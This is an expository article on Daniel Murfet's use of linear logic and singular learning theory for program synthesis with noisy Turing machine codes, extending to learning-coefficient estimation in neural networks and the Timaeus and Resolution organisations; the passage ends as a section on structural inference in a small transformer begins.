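# Linear logic in Daniel Murfet's singular learning theory approach to program synthesis

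## Linear logic, geometry of interaction and singular learning theory

Program synthesis is the task of finding a program that explains pairs of inputs and outputs. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who did much of this work at the University of Melbourne, has developed an approach with James Clift, James Wallbridge and Will Troiani that treats it as a problem of Bayesian statistics. The approach combines linear logic, a formal system of proof that the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, with singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian inference in models where many different parameters fit the data equally well. Some of Murfet's papers also use geometry of interaction, Girard's theory of what happens inside a proof as it computes. The approach is relevant to research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation that tries to infer a neural network's internal structure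 from its loss landscape.

The programs here are Turing machines, idealised computers that work on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. For each state $q$ and symbol $\sigma$ read from the tape, a rule specifies the symbol $\sigma'$ to write, the next state $q'$, and whether to move left, move right or stay. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine whose table is written on its description tape. This code is a string of discrete choices. Changing one entry from "move left" to "move right" gives a different machine, which may do something unrelated, and there is no machine halfway between the two. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, point out that the classical model of computation therefore has no nontrivial "space" of programs. Gradient descent needs such a space, so using it requires defining what it means to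 move a small distance from a program.

Clift and Murfet (2018), in *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic*, start from the observation that a symbol cannot change by a small amount, but an observer's confidence in it can. One can replace the symbol $\sigma_0$ with a probability distribution that puts $1-h$ on $\sigma_0$ and spreads the remaining $h$ over the other symbols. If the chance of a wrong output is then $f(h)$, the derivative $f'(0)$ measures how strongly the output depends on that symbol. Replacing every entry in this way gives a noisy code, which is a Turing machine code in which each entry is a probability distribution over possible values. Ordinary machines are the noisy codes in which each entry has one value with certainty. Clift and colleagues also give a physical reason to consider noisy codes. A real magnetic memory never stays in one exact microscopic state, but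 fluctuates among many states close to the one that engineers identify with the code.

This leaves open how uncertainty about an entry becomes uncertainty about the output. The textbook rule is to draw the entry's value once and run the program on it. Clift and Murfet reject that rule because the result then depends only on the function the program computes, so two programs that compute it by different methods would have the same derivative. They needed a rule that accounts for each separate time a program consults the entry, which linear logic records.

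### Linear logic

In ordinary logic, a proof can use a hypothesis more than once. For example, after deriving B from A and "A implies B", we can still use A. Linear logic treats a hypothesis as a resource that a proof must use exactly once.

Murfet (2014), in *Logic and linear algebra*, explains linear logic to mathematicians from other fields. Each line of a proof is a sequent, $A_1, \dots, A_n \vdash B$, meaning that the resources $A_1$ to $A_n$ suffice to produce $B$. The formula $A \multimap B$ stands for a way of turning one $A$ into one $B$, and $A \otimes B$ for an $A$ together with a $B$. Proofs start from axioms of the form $A \vdash A$ and grow by fixed rules. With these connectives alone, one can express the composition of two functions but not the squaring of a function, which uses the function twice by applying it to its own result.

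Girard's remedy is the exponential, written !, an operator that marks a formula as one that a proof may copy or discard. Four rules govern it ($\Gamma$ stands for any further hypotheses):

| Rule | From | To | As a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dereliction | $\Gamma, A \vdash B$ | $\Gamma, !A \vdash B$ | use a copy |
| Contraction | $\Gamma, !A, !A \vdash B$ | $\Gamma, !A \vdash B$ | make two copies from one |
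| Weakening | $\Gamma \vdash B$ | $\Gamma, !A \vdash B$ | discard the input |
| Promotion | $!\Gamma \vdash A$ | $!\Gamma \vdash !A$ | make a result reusable |

The table may seem backwards at first, because contraction turns a proof that requires two copies of $!A$ into one that requires only one. Whoever runs the new proof supplies a single $!A$, and the proof copies it internally. Girard could now recover the implication of ordinary logic by writing "A implies B" as $!A \multimap B$, a linear implication that gives $B$ from an $A$ that can be used any number of times, including zero.

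Proofs of this kind are also programs. A proof of $A \multimap B$ takes an $A$ and returns a $B$. The cut rule joins a proof of $A$ to another proof that has $A$ among its hypotheses, much as a mathematician cites a lemma, and this amounts to giving a program an input. Cut-elimination, which goes back to Gerhard Gentzen's work on the consistency of arithmetic, replaces the citations step by step with the lemma's own proof. This process runs the program, and the resulting cut-free proof is the output.

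Murfet's main example is the squaring of a function, which uses its input twice:

1. $A,\; A \multimap A \vdash A$. An $A$ and a function from $A$ to $A$ give an $A$.
2. $A,\; A \multimap A,\; A \multimap A \vdash A$. A second function acts on the result of the first.
3. $A \multimap A,\; A \multimap A \vdash A \multimap A$. With the starting $A$ moved to the right-hand side, two functions give their composite.
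4. $!(A \multimap A),\; !(A \multimap A) \vdash A \multimap A$. Two derelictions, one for each function.
5. $!(A \multimap A) \vdash A \multimap A$. One contraction merges the two hypotheses.

The numbered proof can take a proof $\pi$ of $A \vdash A$ as input. Promotion first marks $\pi$ as reusable, and a cut connects it to the hypothesis in line 5. Cut-elimination then splits the promoted $\pi$ into two copies at the contraction and removes the ! from each copy at its dereliction. The remaining cuts are linear and compose the two copies, so the output is $\pi$ followed by $\pi$. The numbered proof corresponds to the lambda-calculus term $\lambda y.\lambda x.\,y(y\,x)$, which encodes the number 2.

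Lines 4 and 5 matter most for what Clift and Murfet wanted. Each use of the input has its own dereliction, so an uncertain input could be misread at two distinct places, which are absent from a bare description of the function as "square the input".

### Geometry of interaction

A semantics for a logic assigns to each proof a mathematical object, its denotation. In the usual kind of semantics, a proof and its cut-free form have the same denotation, so running the proof as a program does not change it. In 1989 Girard began the geometry of interaction, a research programme that models execution itself mathematically.

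Seiller (2013), in *Interaction Graphs*, explains the change. A proof that leads from $A$ to $B$ is no longer a function from one to the other. It is an operator $P$ on a combined space $H \oplus K$, where $H$ belongs to the argument and $K$ to the result. The argument is an operator $a$ on $H$. To run the program is to find the operator $R$ on $K$ that solves a feedback equation: $R(\xi) = \xi'$ when there are $\eta, \eta'$ in $H$ with

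$$P(\eta \oplus \xi) = \eta' \oplus \xi' \quad\text{and}\quad a(\eta') = \eta.$$

What leaves $P$ on the argument's side passes through $a$ and comes back in. Split $P$ into blocks, with $P_{HK}$ for the part that carries $K$ into $H$ and so on, and the solution, when the sum converges, is

$$R = P_{KK} + \sum_{k \ge 0} P_{KH}\, a\, (P_{HH}\, a)^k\, P_{HK}.$$

Each term describes a path that a signal can take. The signal enters on the result's side, passes back and forth between program and argument some number of times, and leaves on the same side. The first term, $P_{KK}$, describes signals that never reach the argument. For the program that returns its input unchanged, $P$ swaps $H$ and $K$, so $P_{HH}$ and $P_{KK}$ vanish, only one path remains, and $R = a$, as it should. Seiller's version replaces the operators with graphs, and execution becomes the collection of paths whose edges alternate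 between the two graphs.

Two papers by Murfet and Troiani take up this programme using algebraic geometry. In *Elimination and cut-elimination in multiplicative linear logic*, Murfet and Troiani (2022) model proofs without the exponential as systems of polynomial equations, with one variable for each occurrence of an atomic formula. Cut-elimination then corresponds to Buchberger's algorithm, a standard computer algebra method for eliminating variables. For example, from $A_1 = A'$, $A' = A$ and $A = A_2$, the algorithm derives $A_1 = A_2$ and eliminates $A'$ and $A$. They present this as a new perspective on geometry of interaction. In *Linear Logic and the Hilbert Scheme*, Troiani and Murfet (2025) extend the model to a restricted class of proofs with the exponential. They use the Hilbert scheme, a space in which each point represents a whole system of equations. Contraction sets two such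 points equal, so the exponential contributes "equations between equations". Girard's 1989 model instead handled copying as in Hilbert's hotel, using an infinite space with room for infinitely many copies.

Neither model involves learning from data, and the synthesis results are not an application of them. Troiani and Murfet trace the connection between linear logic and statistical learning theory to another interpretation, the Sweedler semantics, in which a proof denotes a linear map between vector spaces. They also note that the logic in question cannot express every algorithm but can express running a Turing machine for a finite number of steps, and the synthesis papers require only the latter.

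### Singular learning theory

With noisy codes filling a continuous space $W$, the search for a program turns into inference. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, take a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over noisy codes and $n$ examples $D_n = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$. Let $p(y \mid x, w)$ be the probability that the noisy code $w$ gives output $y$ on input $x$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

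$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\, \varphi(w), \qquad L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

$L_n$ is the loss on the sample, $L$ is its average over all possible samples, and the constant $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood. Any single point in a continuous space has probability zero, so it makes sense to compare two programs by the posterior probabilities of small neighbourhoods around their codes.

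Suppose a classical solution exists, meaning an ordinary, noise-free Turing machine that gives the right output on every input considered. Let $K(w)$ be $L(w)$ minus its minimum. Then $K$ is never negative and is zero at the solution, so its gradient is also zero there. Clift and colleagues use this to describe programs as singularities, meaning points where the loss has zero gradient, studied through the shape of the function nearby.

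In a regular model, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl around the best parameter. A model is regular if different parameters always make different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which gives the curvature of the loss at the true parameter, is invertible. Otherwise, it is singular. An example of a singular model is $y = w_1 w_2 x$ plus noise, fitted to data in which $y$ does not depend on $x$. The excess loss is proportional to $w_1^2 w_2^2$, which is zero along both axes, so the loss is not bowl-shaped where the axes cross.

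Clift and colleagues argue that synthesis problems are typically singular. One reason is that if a machine never uses a rule in its table on any of the inputs considered, that entry can take any value without changing the loss.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ puts a number on the shape. It also goes by the name of real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. Take the region near a solution where the excess loss is below $\varepsilon$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be its volume, weighted by the prior. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

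$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A small $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there is a lot of room around the solution in which the loss stays low. In a regular model with $d$ parameters the region is roughly an ellipsoid of width $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, its volume goes as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, and $\lambda = d/2$. The learning coefficient is in this sense half an effective number of parameters, and it need not be a whole number of halves.

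Murfet and Troiani use an equivalent definition of $\lambda$ that is often easier to compute with. The function $\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z \varphi(w)\,dw$ extends to the complex plane, and its largest pole is at $z = -\lambda$.

The single-variable losses $K = w^2$ and $K = w^4$ show the difference. For $w^2$, the region where $K < \varepsilon$ is an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $w^4$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. The zeta function gives the same values. On the interval from $-1$ to $1$, leaving out the prior constant, the integrals are $2/(2z+1)$ and $2/(4z+1)$, with poles at $-1/2$ and $-1/4$. The function $w^4$ has no curvature at zero, so $w$ is a degenerate direction for it.

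Watanabe's free energy formula connects $\lambda$ to the posterior. The free energy $F_n$ is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. For a neighbourhood of a solution $w^*$,

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n + O_p(\log\log n),$$

where the last term stands for random corrections that grow no faster than $\log\log n$. A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. Take the factor $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ out of the integral for the marginal likelihood, and what remains is the integral of $e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)$. The exponential is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 where $K$ is well above it. The integral is therefore about $V(1/n)$, or $n^{-\lambda}$ up to a constant, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$. The argument ignores the difference between the loss on the sample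 and its average, and controlling that difference near a singular point is where Watanabe's theory does its hard work.

Suppose the loss is $w^2$ around one classical solution and $w^4$ around another, with equal prior density at both. Both fit the data perfectly, so the terms in $L_n$ cancel. The free energies then differ by $\tfrac14 \log n$, and the posterior puts about $n^{1/4}$ times as much mass near the flatter solution. This factor is about 32 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ (32.3 with constants included), 10 at $n = 10{,}000$, and only about 3 at $n = 100$. The preference is weak compared with the effect of an actual error, which raises the free energy in proportion to $n$.

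Murfet and Troiani point out that the posterior can prefer a flatter but slightly wrong program until there are enough examples. Suppose the program's error adds 0.001 to the average loss per example and its learning coefficient is lower by 1/4. At $n = 1{,}000$, the error adds 1 unit to the free energy and the flatness subtracts about 1.7, so the posterior favours the wrong program. At $n = 10{,}000$, the error adds 10 and the flatness subtracts only 2.3. The preference switches at around 1,900 examples, and such a switch is called a Bayesian transition in singular learning theory. Murfet and Troiani also warn that the smaller terms of the formula may play a significant role in program synthesis, and they call the learning coefficient a starting point for the theory. A small difference in $\lambda$ would therefore not determine which of two programs the posterior prefers with a realistic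 number of examples.

### How the work developed

Murfet's papers on the vector space semantics, from 2014 onwards, came before any interest in synthesis. Clift wrote a thesis in 2017 and worked with Murfet on two papers that added Turing machines to this work. *Encodings of Turing machines in linear logic* (Clift and Murfet, 2020) works out the denotations of proofs that encode the machines. Their next paper, on derivatives, builds on those encodings. They wanted to know what the derivative of an algorithm computes, and they ended the paper with a theory of gradient descent for Turing machines. Both papers appeared as preprints in May 2018, and a journal published the first in 2020.

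Clift and colleagues introduced singular learning theory to this work in 2021. They stated the synthesis problem in Watanabe's terms, implemented it, and estimated learning coefficients by sampling from the posterior for two small problems, detecting the letter A in a string and checking parity. Tom Waring's master's thesis, listed under October 2021 on Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, developed ways of computing the learning coefficient from polynomials. Murfet and Troiani released *Programs as Singularities* in April 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Earlier papers had established that a program is a singularity of the loss. Murfet and Troiani set out to relate the shape of that singularity to how the program works internally, by counting the misreadings of its code that make the output wrong.

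## How a proof in linear logic makes a program continuous

Counting misreadings requires a precise account of where a running machine uses its code. Murfet and Troiani get this account by writing the operation of a universal machine as a proof in linear logic. They then apply a semantics that turns the proof into a polynomial. Its variables are the probabilities in a noisy code, and its values are the probabilities of the final states.

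### The universal machine and its codes

Murfet and Troiani use a universal machine with four tapes. The working tape holds the simulated machine's tape, and the state tape holds its current state. The description tape holds its rules, each written on five squares as $\sigma\, q\, \sigma'\, q'\, d$, where $d$ is the direction of the move. The staging tape holds the rule currently in use.

To simulate one step, the universal machine scans the description tape from left to right. At each rule it compares $\sigma$ with the symbol under the working head and $q$ with the current state. If both match, it copies $\sigma'$, $q'$ and $d$ to the staging tape. After the last rule it carries out the instructions on the staging tape and returns to the start. With $N$ rules, this cycle takes $10N+5$ of the universal machine's steps, or 65 for six rules.

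Only three of the five squares in each rule can be noisy, because $\sigma$ and $q$ just label the rule. A point in the space $W$ of noisy codes gives every rule three probability distributions: one over the set of symbols $\Sigma$, one over the set of states $Q$, and one over the three possible moves. A distribution over $k$ values has $k-1$ free parameters, because the probabilities sum to 1. Each rule therefore contributes $(|\Sigma|-1)+(|Q|-1)+2$ dimensions, and $W$ has dimension $|\Sigma||Q|(|\Sigma|+|Q|)$. With 3 symbols and 2 states, there are six rules with five dimensions each, so $W$ has 30 dimensions. Its corners are the $18^6$ (about 34 million) ordinary machines.

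A smooth relaxation is a smooth function on noisy codes that agrees with ordinary execution when there is no noise. Here the relaxation is $\Delta\mathrm{step}^t(x, w)$, which gives a distribution over the simulated machine's state after $t$ steps on input $x$. Many smooth functions meet this definition, because it fixes their values only at the corners, where the codes have no noise. Murfet and Troiani use linear logic to choose one.

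### From the machine to a polynomial

The encoding also needs the connective $\&$. Given $A \,\&\, B$, a proof can use one $A$ or one $B$, but not both. Similarly, $A^n$ denotes a choice among $n$ copies of $A$, so a proof of $A^n \multimap A$ can represent one of $n$ values by choosing the corresponding copy. The encoding represents symbols, states and directions this way. A proof can also represent any function that takes finitely many such values and returns another, by going through the cases. The new contents of a square after one step are given by such a function, so Murfet and Troiani build a proof for each square and join successive steps with cuts.

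Girard had already encoded Turing machines in linear logic, but his encoding was not suited to taking derivatives. It took a number $n$ as input and ran the machine for $n$ steps, which required quantifiers that range over formulas. Clift and Murfet explain in their paper on encodings that it was unclear how derivatives should interact with such quantifiers. Girard also stored the tape as two long binary integers, whereas the natural way to make a small change to a tape is to change one square. Clift and Murfet developed four encodings with different trade-offs, and the synthesis work builds on one that represents each square separately.

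The resulting proof is plain, meaning that it uses each input a fixed number of times, whatever the inputs are. Formally, a proof of $!A_1, \dots, !A_r \vdash B$ is plain if it is equivalent under cut-elimination to a proof with two parts. The upper part, called the linear part $\pi$, uses $n_1$ separate copies of $A_1$, $n_2$ of $A_2$ and so on, with no ! on these hypotheses. The lower part applies a dereliction to each copy, then uses contractions to merge the copies of each input. If $n_i = 0$, a weakening introduces the unused input. The proof that composes a function with itself is plain and uses two copies of its input. Multiplication of two numbers in the same encoding is not plain, because the value of one input determines how many times the other is repeated.

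The Sweedler semantics, named after the algebraist Moss Sweedler, interprets proofs as linear maps between vector spaces. It interprets $A \otimes B$ as a tensor product, $A \,\&\, B$ as a direct sum, and $A \multimap B$ as the space of linear maps from the vector space for $A$ to the one for $B$. A linear map cannot square its input, so the exponential has to supply the non-linearity.

If $V$ is the vector space for $A$, the space for $!A$ is the cofree coalgebra on $V$, written $!V$. A coalgebra is a vector space with a linear map $\Delta$ for copying, from the space to its tensor product with itself, and another linear map for discarding. (This $\Delta$ is unrelated to the one in $\Delta\mathrm{step}^t$.) "Cofree" means that $!V$ is the universal coalgebra with a linear map $d$ to $V$. For every vector $v$ in $V$ it contains an element $|\emptyset\rangle_v$ with

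$$\Delta|\emptyset\rangle_v = |\emptyset\rangle_v \otimes |\emptyset\rangle_v, \qquad d|\emptyset\rangle_v = v.$$

Contraction becomes $\Delta$ and dereliction becomes $d$. Both maps are linear, but the map $v \mapsto |\emptyset\rangle_v$ is not. Copying $|\emptyset\rangle_v$ and applying $d$ to each copy gives $v \otimes v$, which is quadratic in $v$.

A noisy entry is a weighted sum $\sum_\rho x_\rho\,\rho$ of the proofs for its possible values, where $x_\rho$ is the probability of $\rho$. If the proof uses the entry $n$ times, the semantics supplies $n$ copies of this sum to the linear part. Multiplying out the copies gives the coefficient of each output $\tau$:

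$$f^\tau(x) = \sum_{\pi(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n) = \tau} x_{\rho_1} x_{\rho_2} \cdots x_{\rho_n}.$$

The sum runs over all sequences of $n$ values that lead to the output $\tau$. Summed over all outputs, these polynomials give $(\sum_\rho x_\rho)^n = 1$, so the linear map sends probability distributions to probability distributions. Reading off the coefficients also requires the vectors for different outputs to be linearly independent, which Clift and Murfet proved for the data types they needed. With one such factor for each entry on the description tape, this polynomial function is the smooth relaxation $\Delta\mathrm{step}^t$.

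### A fresh sample for every use

Each term of $f^\tau$ is a product of probabilities, one for each use of the entry. The product is the probability of a sequence of independent draws, so the polynomial describes a machine that draws a new sample each time it uses the entry. Clift and Murfet summarise the rule as "dereliction as sampling".

The coalgebra also contains the textbook rule, in which a single draw fixes the value for the whole run. A distribution that gives probability $a_i$ to $\alpha_i$ corresponds to two different vectors:

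$$\sum_i a_i\,|\emptyset\rangle_{\alpha_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\emptyset\rangle_{\sum_i a_i \alpha_i}.$$

Applying $\Delta$ to the first vector gives pairs of copies that always agree, while applying it to the second gives two independent copies of the distribution. Clift and Murfet use the second.

For example, suppose a program reads one bit twice and outputs the XOR of the two readings, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The bit is 0, so the correct output is 0, but each reading has probability $w$ of returning 1. With fresh samples, the output is wrong when exactly one reading is wrong, which has probability $2w(1-w)$, or 18% for $w = 0.1$. If the whole code is drawn once, the two readings always agree, so the output is always correct.

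A second program could output 0 without reading the bit. It computes the same function, but noise in the bit never affects it. Fresh sampling distinguishes the two programs, but a single draw does not.

Repeated reads of an intermediate result are also independent. Suppose the first program instead reads the bit once, writes the result in a scratch square, and then reads that square twice. An ordinary machine would find the same symbol both times, so the XOR would be 0 even if the bit had been misread. In the linear logic model, each use of the scratch square requires its own sample, and therefore a separate draw of the original bit, so the probability of a wrong output is again $2w(1-w)$.

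Murfet and Troiani call the route by which a copy of a description tape entry reaches the final output a computation path. They list these paths for a simulation of two steps:

| Entry | Paths with $N$ rules | With six rules |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol to write, $\sigma'$ | $N$ | 6 |
| Next state, $q'$ | $N+2$ | 8 |
| Direction, $d$ | $N$ | 6 |

The symbol written in the first step has $N$ paths because the second step compares it with the symbol in each of the $N$ rules. A direction also has $N$ paths, since the head's move determines which symbol is compared. The next state has $N$ paths through comparisons and two more. In one, the second step uses it directly as the new state. In the other, no rule matches in the second step, so the machine keeps the state from the first. The description tape has a rule for every combination of symbol and state, so a match can fail only because different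 comparisons use independent samples.

The model measures how an algorithm's output depends on each separate use of its code, including the indirect uses. Clift and colleagues introduced it informally as a machine that samples whenever it reads an entry on the description tape, and Murfet and Troiani compare the machine's connection with that tape to a noisy channel. The model is still a poor description of faulty hardware, because a real machine that wrote a wrong symbol would read the same wrong symbol at every later comparison.

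Clift and Murfet also give a Bayesian interpretation. They imagine an observer who knows a machine's rules but is unsure what is on its tape. A standard Bayesian observer tracks the joint distribution of the state and all the tape squares. A "naive" observer keeps a separate distribution for each and combines them as if they were independent, as a naive Bayes classifier does with the features of its data. The proof's polynomials give exactly the naive observer's beliefs. With this approximation, one step of gradient descent on a code takes time polynomial in the code's length, compared with exponential time under standard probability.

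### Derivatives that count errors

The logicians Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier introduced a derivative for programs in 2003, in a system called the differential lambda-calculus. Its counterpart in the Sweedler semantics uses another element of the coalgebra, $|\nu\rangle_\rho$, which represents a small change from $\rho$ in the direction $\nu$. Copying it follows the product rule:

$$\Delta|\nu\rangle_\rho = |\nu\rangle_\rho \otimes |\emptyset\rangle_\rho + |\emptyset\rangle_\rho \otimes |\nu\rangle_\rho, \qquad d|\nu\rangle_\rho = \nu.$$

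After $n$ copies and $n$ derelictions, the result is a sum of $n$ terms:

$$\nu \otimes \rho \otimes \cdots \otimes \rho \;+\; \rho \otimes \nu \otimes \cdots \otimes \rho \;+\; \cdots \;+\; \rho \otimes \cdots \otimes \rho \otimes \nu.$$

Each term replaces exactly one copy of $\rho$ with $\nu$. The derivative is therefore the sum of the results from running the program with each use of the input changed separately.

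Murfet and Troiani borrow the term "error syndrome" from the theory of error-correcting codes. An error syndrome records which copies of which code entries were misread during one execution, and what each was misread as. Formally, it assigns to every computation path either 0, for a correct reading, or a number that identifies the wrong value. Its weight records how many errors of each kind it contains.

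In the simplest case, a plain proof $\psi$ has one input, with correct value 0 and wrong value 1. Murfet and Troiani prove in their Theorem 4.7 that

$$[\![\psi]\!]\,\big|[\![1]\!]-[\![0]\!]\big\rangle_{[\![0]\!]} = \sum_{\tau \neq \psi(0)} A_\tau \big([\![\tau]\!] - [\![\psi(0)]\!]\big),$$

where double brackets stand for denotations and $A_\tau$ is the number of error syndromes with exactly one error that produce the output $\tau$. The left-hand side is the derivative as the input moves from 0 towards 1. The right-hand side transfers probability from the correct output to each wrong output $\tau$, at a rate equal to the number of single misreadings that cause it.

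The XOR program has four error syndromes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The two with a single error, 01 and 10, both make the output wrong, so $A_1 = 2$. The syndrome 11 gives the correct output because its two errors cancel. So the error probability is $2w(1-w)$, and its derivative, $2-4w$, is also 2 at $w=0$.

Higher derivatives count syndromes with more errors, using weights that can be negative. For the XOR program, the general formula gives the second derivative as $-2$ times the number of harmful single errors plus 2 times the number of harmful double errors. This is $-2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 0 = -4$, which agrees with differentiating $2-4w$.

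Given the polynomial, the theorem is little more than the product rule. It is interesting because proof theory already had this derivative but no settled account of what it computes. Ehrhard and Regnier had interpreted the sum of terms as a non-deterministic choice of which occurrence to replace. Clift and Murfet object that this explains which outputs can occur but not how many times each appears in the sum. In their account, these multiplicities give the rate at which the output probabilities change. As a result, gradient descent tends to prioritise the parts of the code that a program uses more often.

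### How much depends on the choices

In an appendix, Murfet and Troiani ask whether "all this linear logic stuff is really necessary", and they answer no. One could list the computation paths, define noisy execution in terms of them, and derive the same geometry without mentioning proofs. They keep linear logic because the origin of the paths would otherwise be unexplained. In linear logic, the paths come from a general procedure in which one encodes the universal machine and cut-elimination determines where each copy goes. This is a good reason to use linear logic, but since the geometry can be derived without it, the results about loss functions do not depend on accepting linear logic as a theory of computation.

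The choice of universal machine matters more. Murfet and Troiani describe a "cheating" machine, an ordinary universal machine with an extra subroutine that recognises a certain part of a simulated program, skips its computation and looks up the answer in a built-in table. The internal structure of the skipped part would not show up in the geometry.

Murfet and Troiani conclude that a program's internal structure depends on both its list of rules and the process that executes them. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for an output, also depends on the universal machine, but only up to a constant. No comparable theorem exists here, and they say it is unclear what one could hope to prove. Anyone who claims that the posterior gives more weight to one program than another therefore has to specify the universal machine.

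Some evidence suggests that the results hold under smaller changes. Clift and Murfet show that two quite different encodings of a Turing machine's step, one of them based on Girard's, lead to the same rule for propagating uncertainty. *Smooth relaxation preserving Turing machines* (2021) gives a general way to simulate a machine with several tapes on one with a single tape, so that uncertainty propagates equivalently. Neither result covers all reasonable encodings, and Murfet and Troiani accept that some encodings might change the geometry.

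Murfet and Troiani argue that this smooth relaxation deserves more attention than others because a small change in its parameters has a precise meaning as a change to the program's execution. It has this meaning because every derivative is a weighted count of specific misreadings. In other smooth relaxations, a small parameter change generally has no such meaning. Every smooth relaxation does have a loss function whose geometry affects learning, and many will show unused parts of a program as directions in which the loss is flat.

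The reply works against an arbitrary interpolation between codes, and against the single-draw rule, which cannot distinguish the two programs that output 0. It does not show that linear logic gives the only suitable relaxation. A machine could instead draw a fresh sample each time it physically reads the description tape, then keep whatever it writes. Its output probabilities would also be polynomials, and their derivatives would also count misreadings, but it would treat the program with the scratch square differently. Murfet and Troiani claim to have built one map that preserves structure, and they explicitly do not claim that it is unique.

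The simulating machine is only "pseudo-universal", because the sets of symbols and states it can simulate are fixed in advance, and each symbol or state must fit in a single square. With large enough sets, it can simulate any finite collection of machines, which is enough for comparing candidate programs.

The fixed number of steps $t$ is a more serious restriction. A correct program may halt well before $t$, but a misreading can send it into a computation that never halts. The geometry can therefore depend on $t$ even when the error-free output does not. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge this limitation and suggest that there would be a more principled reason for fixing $t$ if one could prove that the posterior strongly disfavours programs that fail to halt after small errors.

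The method covers only plain proofs. Nobody knows whether uncertainty propagates in the same way through proofs that use an input a variable number of times. This is one reason the work concerns Turing machines. Clift and Murfet originally set out to synthesise proofs, with the possible proofs of a formula in place of the possible codes of a machine. The theory would work the same way for any plain proof, but Murfet and Troiani also wanted natural examples they could calculate. Turing machine codes are short, people can write them by hand, and each entry has a clear meaning.

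## From Turing machines to the neural networks studied at Timaeus

The posterior can give more weight to one of two Turing machines that produce the same outputs, because the loss can have a different shape around each of them. Murfet and Troiani generalize this into a view they call structural Bayesianism. On this view, a Bayesian posterior depends on how a model computes as well as on what it outputs, so a model's internal structure may be recoverable from the geometry of its loss. They support this with worked examples for Turing machines and offer it as a hypothesis for neural networks.

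They argue that it can be extended because, in both kinds of model, a small change in a parameter is a small, local change to the algorithm. In a noisy code it changes the probability of one misreading, and in a network it changes the strength of a connection between particular neurons. Some changes have no effect on the output, and others have an effect that a change elsewhere can cancel. The directions in which the loss stays flat therefore give information about which parts of the algorithm can compensate for one another.

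Much of the Turing machine account does not carry over to neural networks. A network's output is already a smooth function of its weights, so linear logic is not needed to provide a smooth relaxation. There is no finite list of ways to misread a weight, so there are no error syndromes to count. The closest thing to a computation path comes from the chain rule. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the sum of contributions from every use of that weight. But these contributions are real numbers of either sign, and each one may not correspond to a recognisable failure of the algorithm.

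This gap matters because Murfet and Troiani defend their own smooth relaxation on this ground. Taken at face value, their argument gives no reason to expect the geometry of a neural network's loss to reflect its algorithm, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

The hypothesis matters for alignment because behavioural tests only examine outputs. Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning* that models that perform identically on evaluations may generalise differently to new kinds of input. If two such networks compute their answers differently, and the loss landscape reflects the difference, researchers could tell them apart without finding an input on which their outputs differ.

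### Timaeus and Resolution

Timaeus is a non-profit that uses singular learning theory to study how training data shapes the behaviour of AI systems. It aims to build tools that show how capabilities and values emerge during training, and to use those tools to intervene. Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct its research, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

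In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute had formed a larger non-profit, Sequent. Murfet is on its founding team, along with Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist. The founders renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch because they had found a formal verification startup called Sequent. Irving said the new name refers to a method of proof in first-order logic and to the resolution of singularities, the technique from algebraic geometry that Watanabe's theory rests on.

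Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs. Singular learning theory is one of several approaches Resolution is pursuing. In its launch announcement, Resolution suggests that the theory might show when to intervene in training but cannot determine what behaviour to aim for.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

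Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained weights $w^*$ and draw many nearby settings $w$ from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term favours weights with a low loss, more strongly for larger $\beta$. The second acts as a tether to $w^*$, with strength $\gamma$. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these draws, scaled by $n\beta$:

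$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The single-variable losses $w^2$ and $w^4$ show why the scaling works. Without the tether, draws for $w^2$ follow a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$, which is also the average rise in loss. For $w^4$ the average rise is $1/(4n\beta)$. Multiplying these averages by $n\beta$ gives estimates of 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values of $\lambda$.

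A real network has too many weights for exact sampling. The usual substitute is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step of gradient descent. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced this way of estimating $\lambda$ in 2023. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues used the estimate to mark stages of learning in small transformers. The same year, George Wang and colleagues refined it to measure one component of a network at a time, and the refined estimate distinguished attention heads with different roles. The later work at Timaeus builds on these methods.

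### Studies of structure in networks

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for components that respond in similar ways to changes in the training data. They used a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained on part of a large text collection called the Pile. The transformer has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

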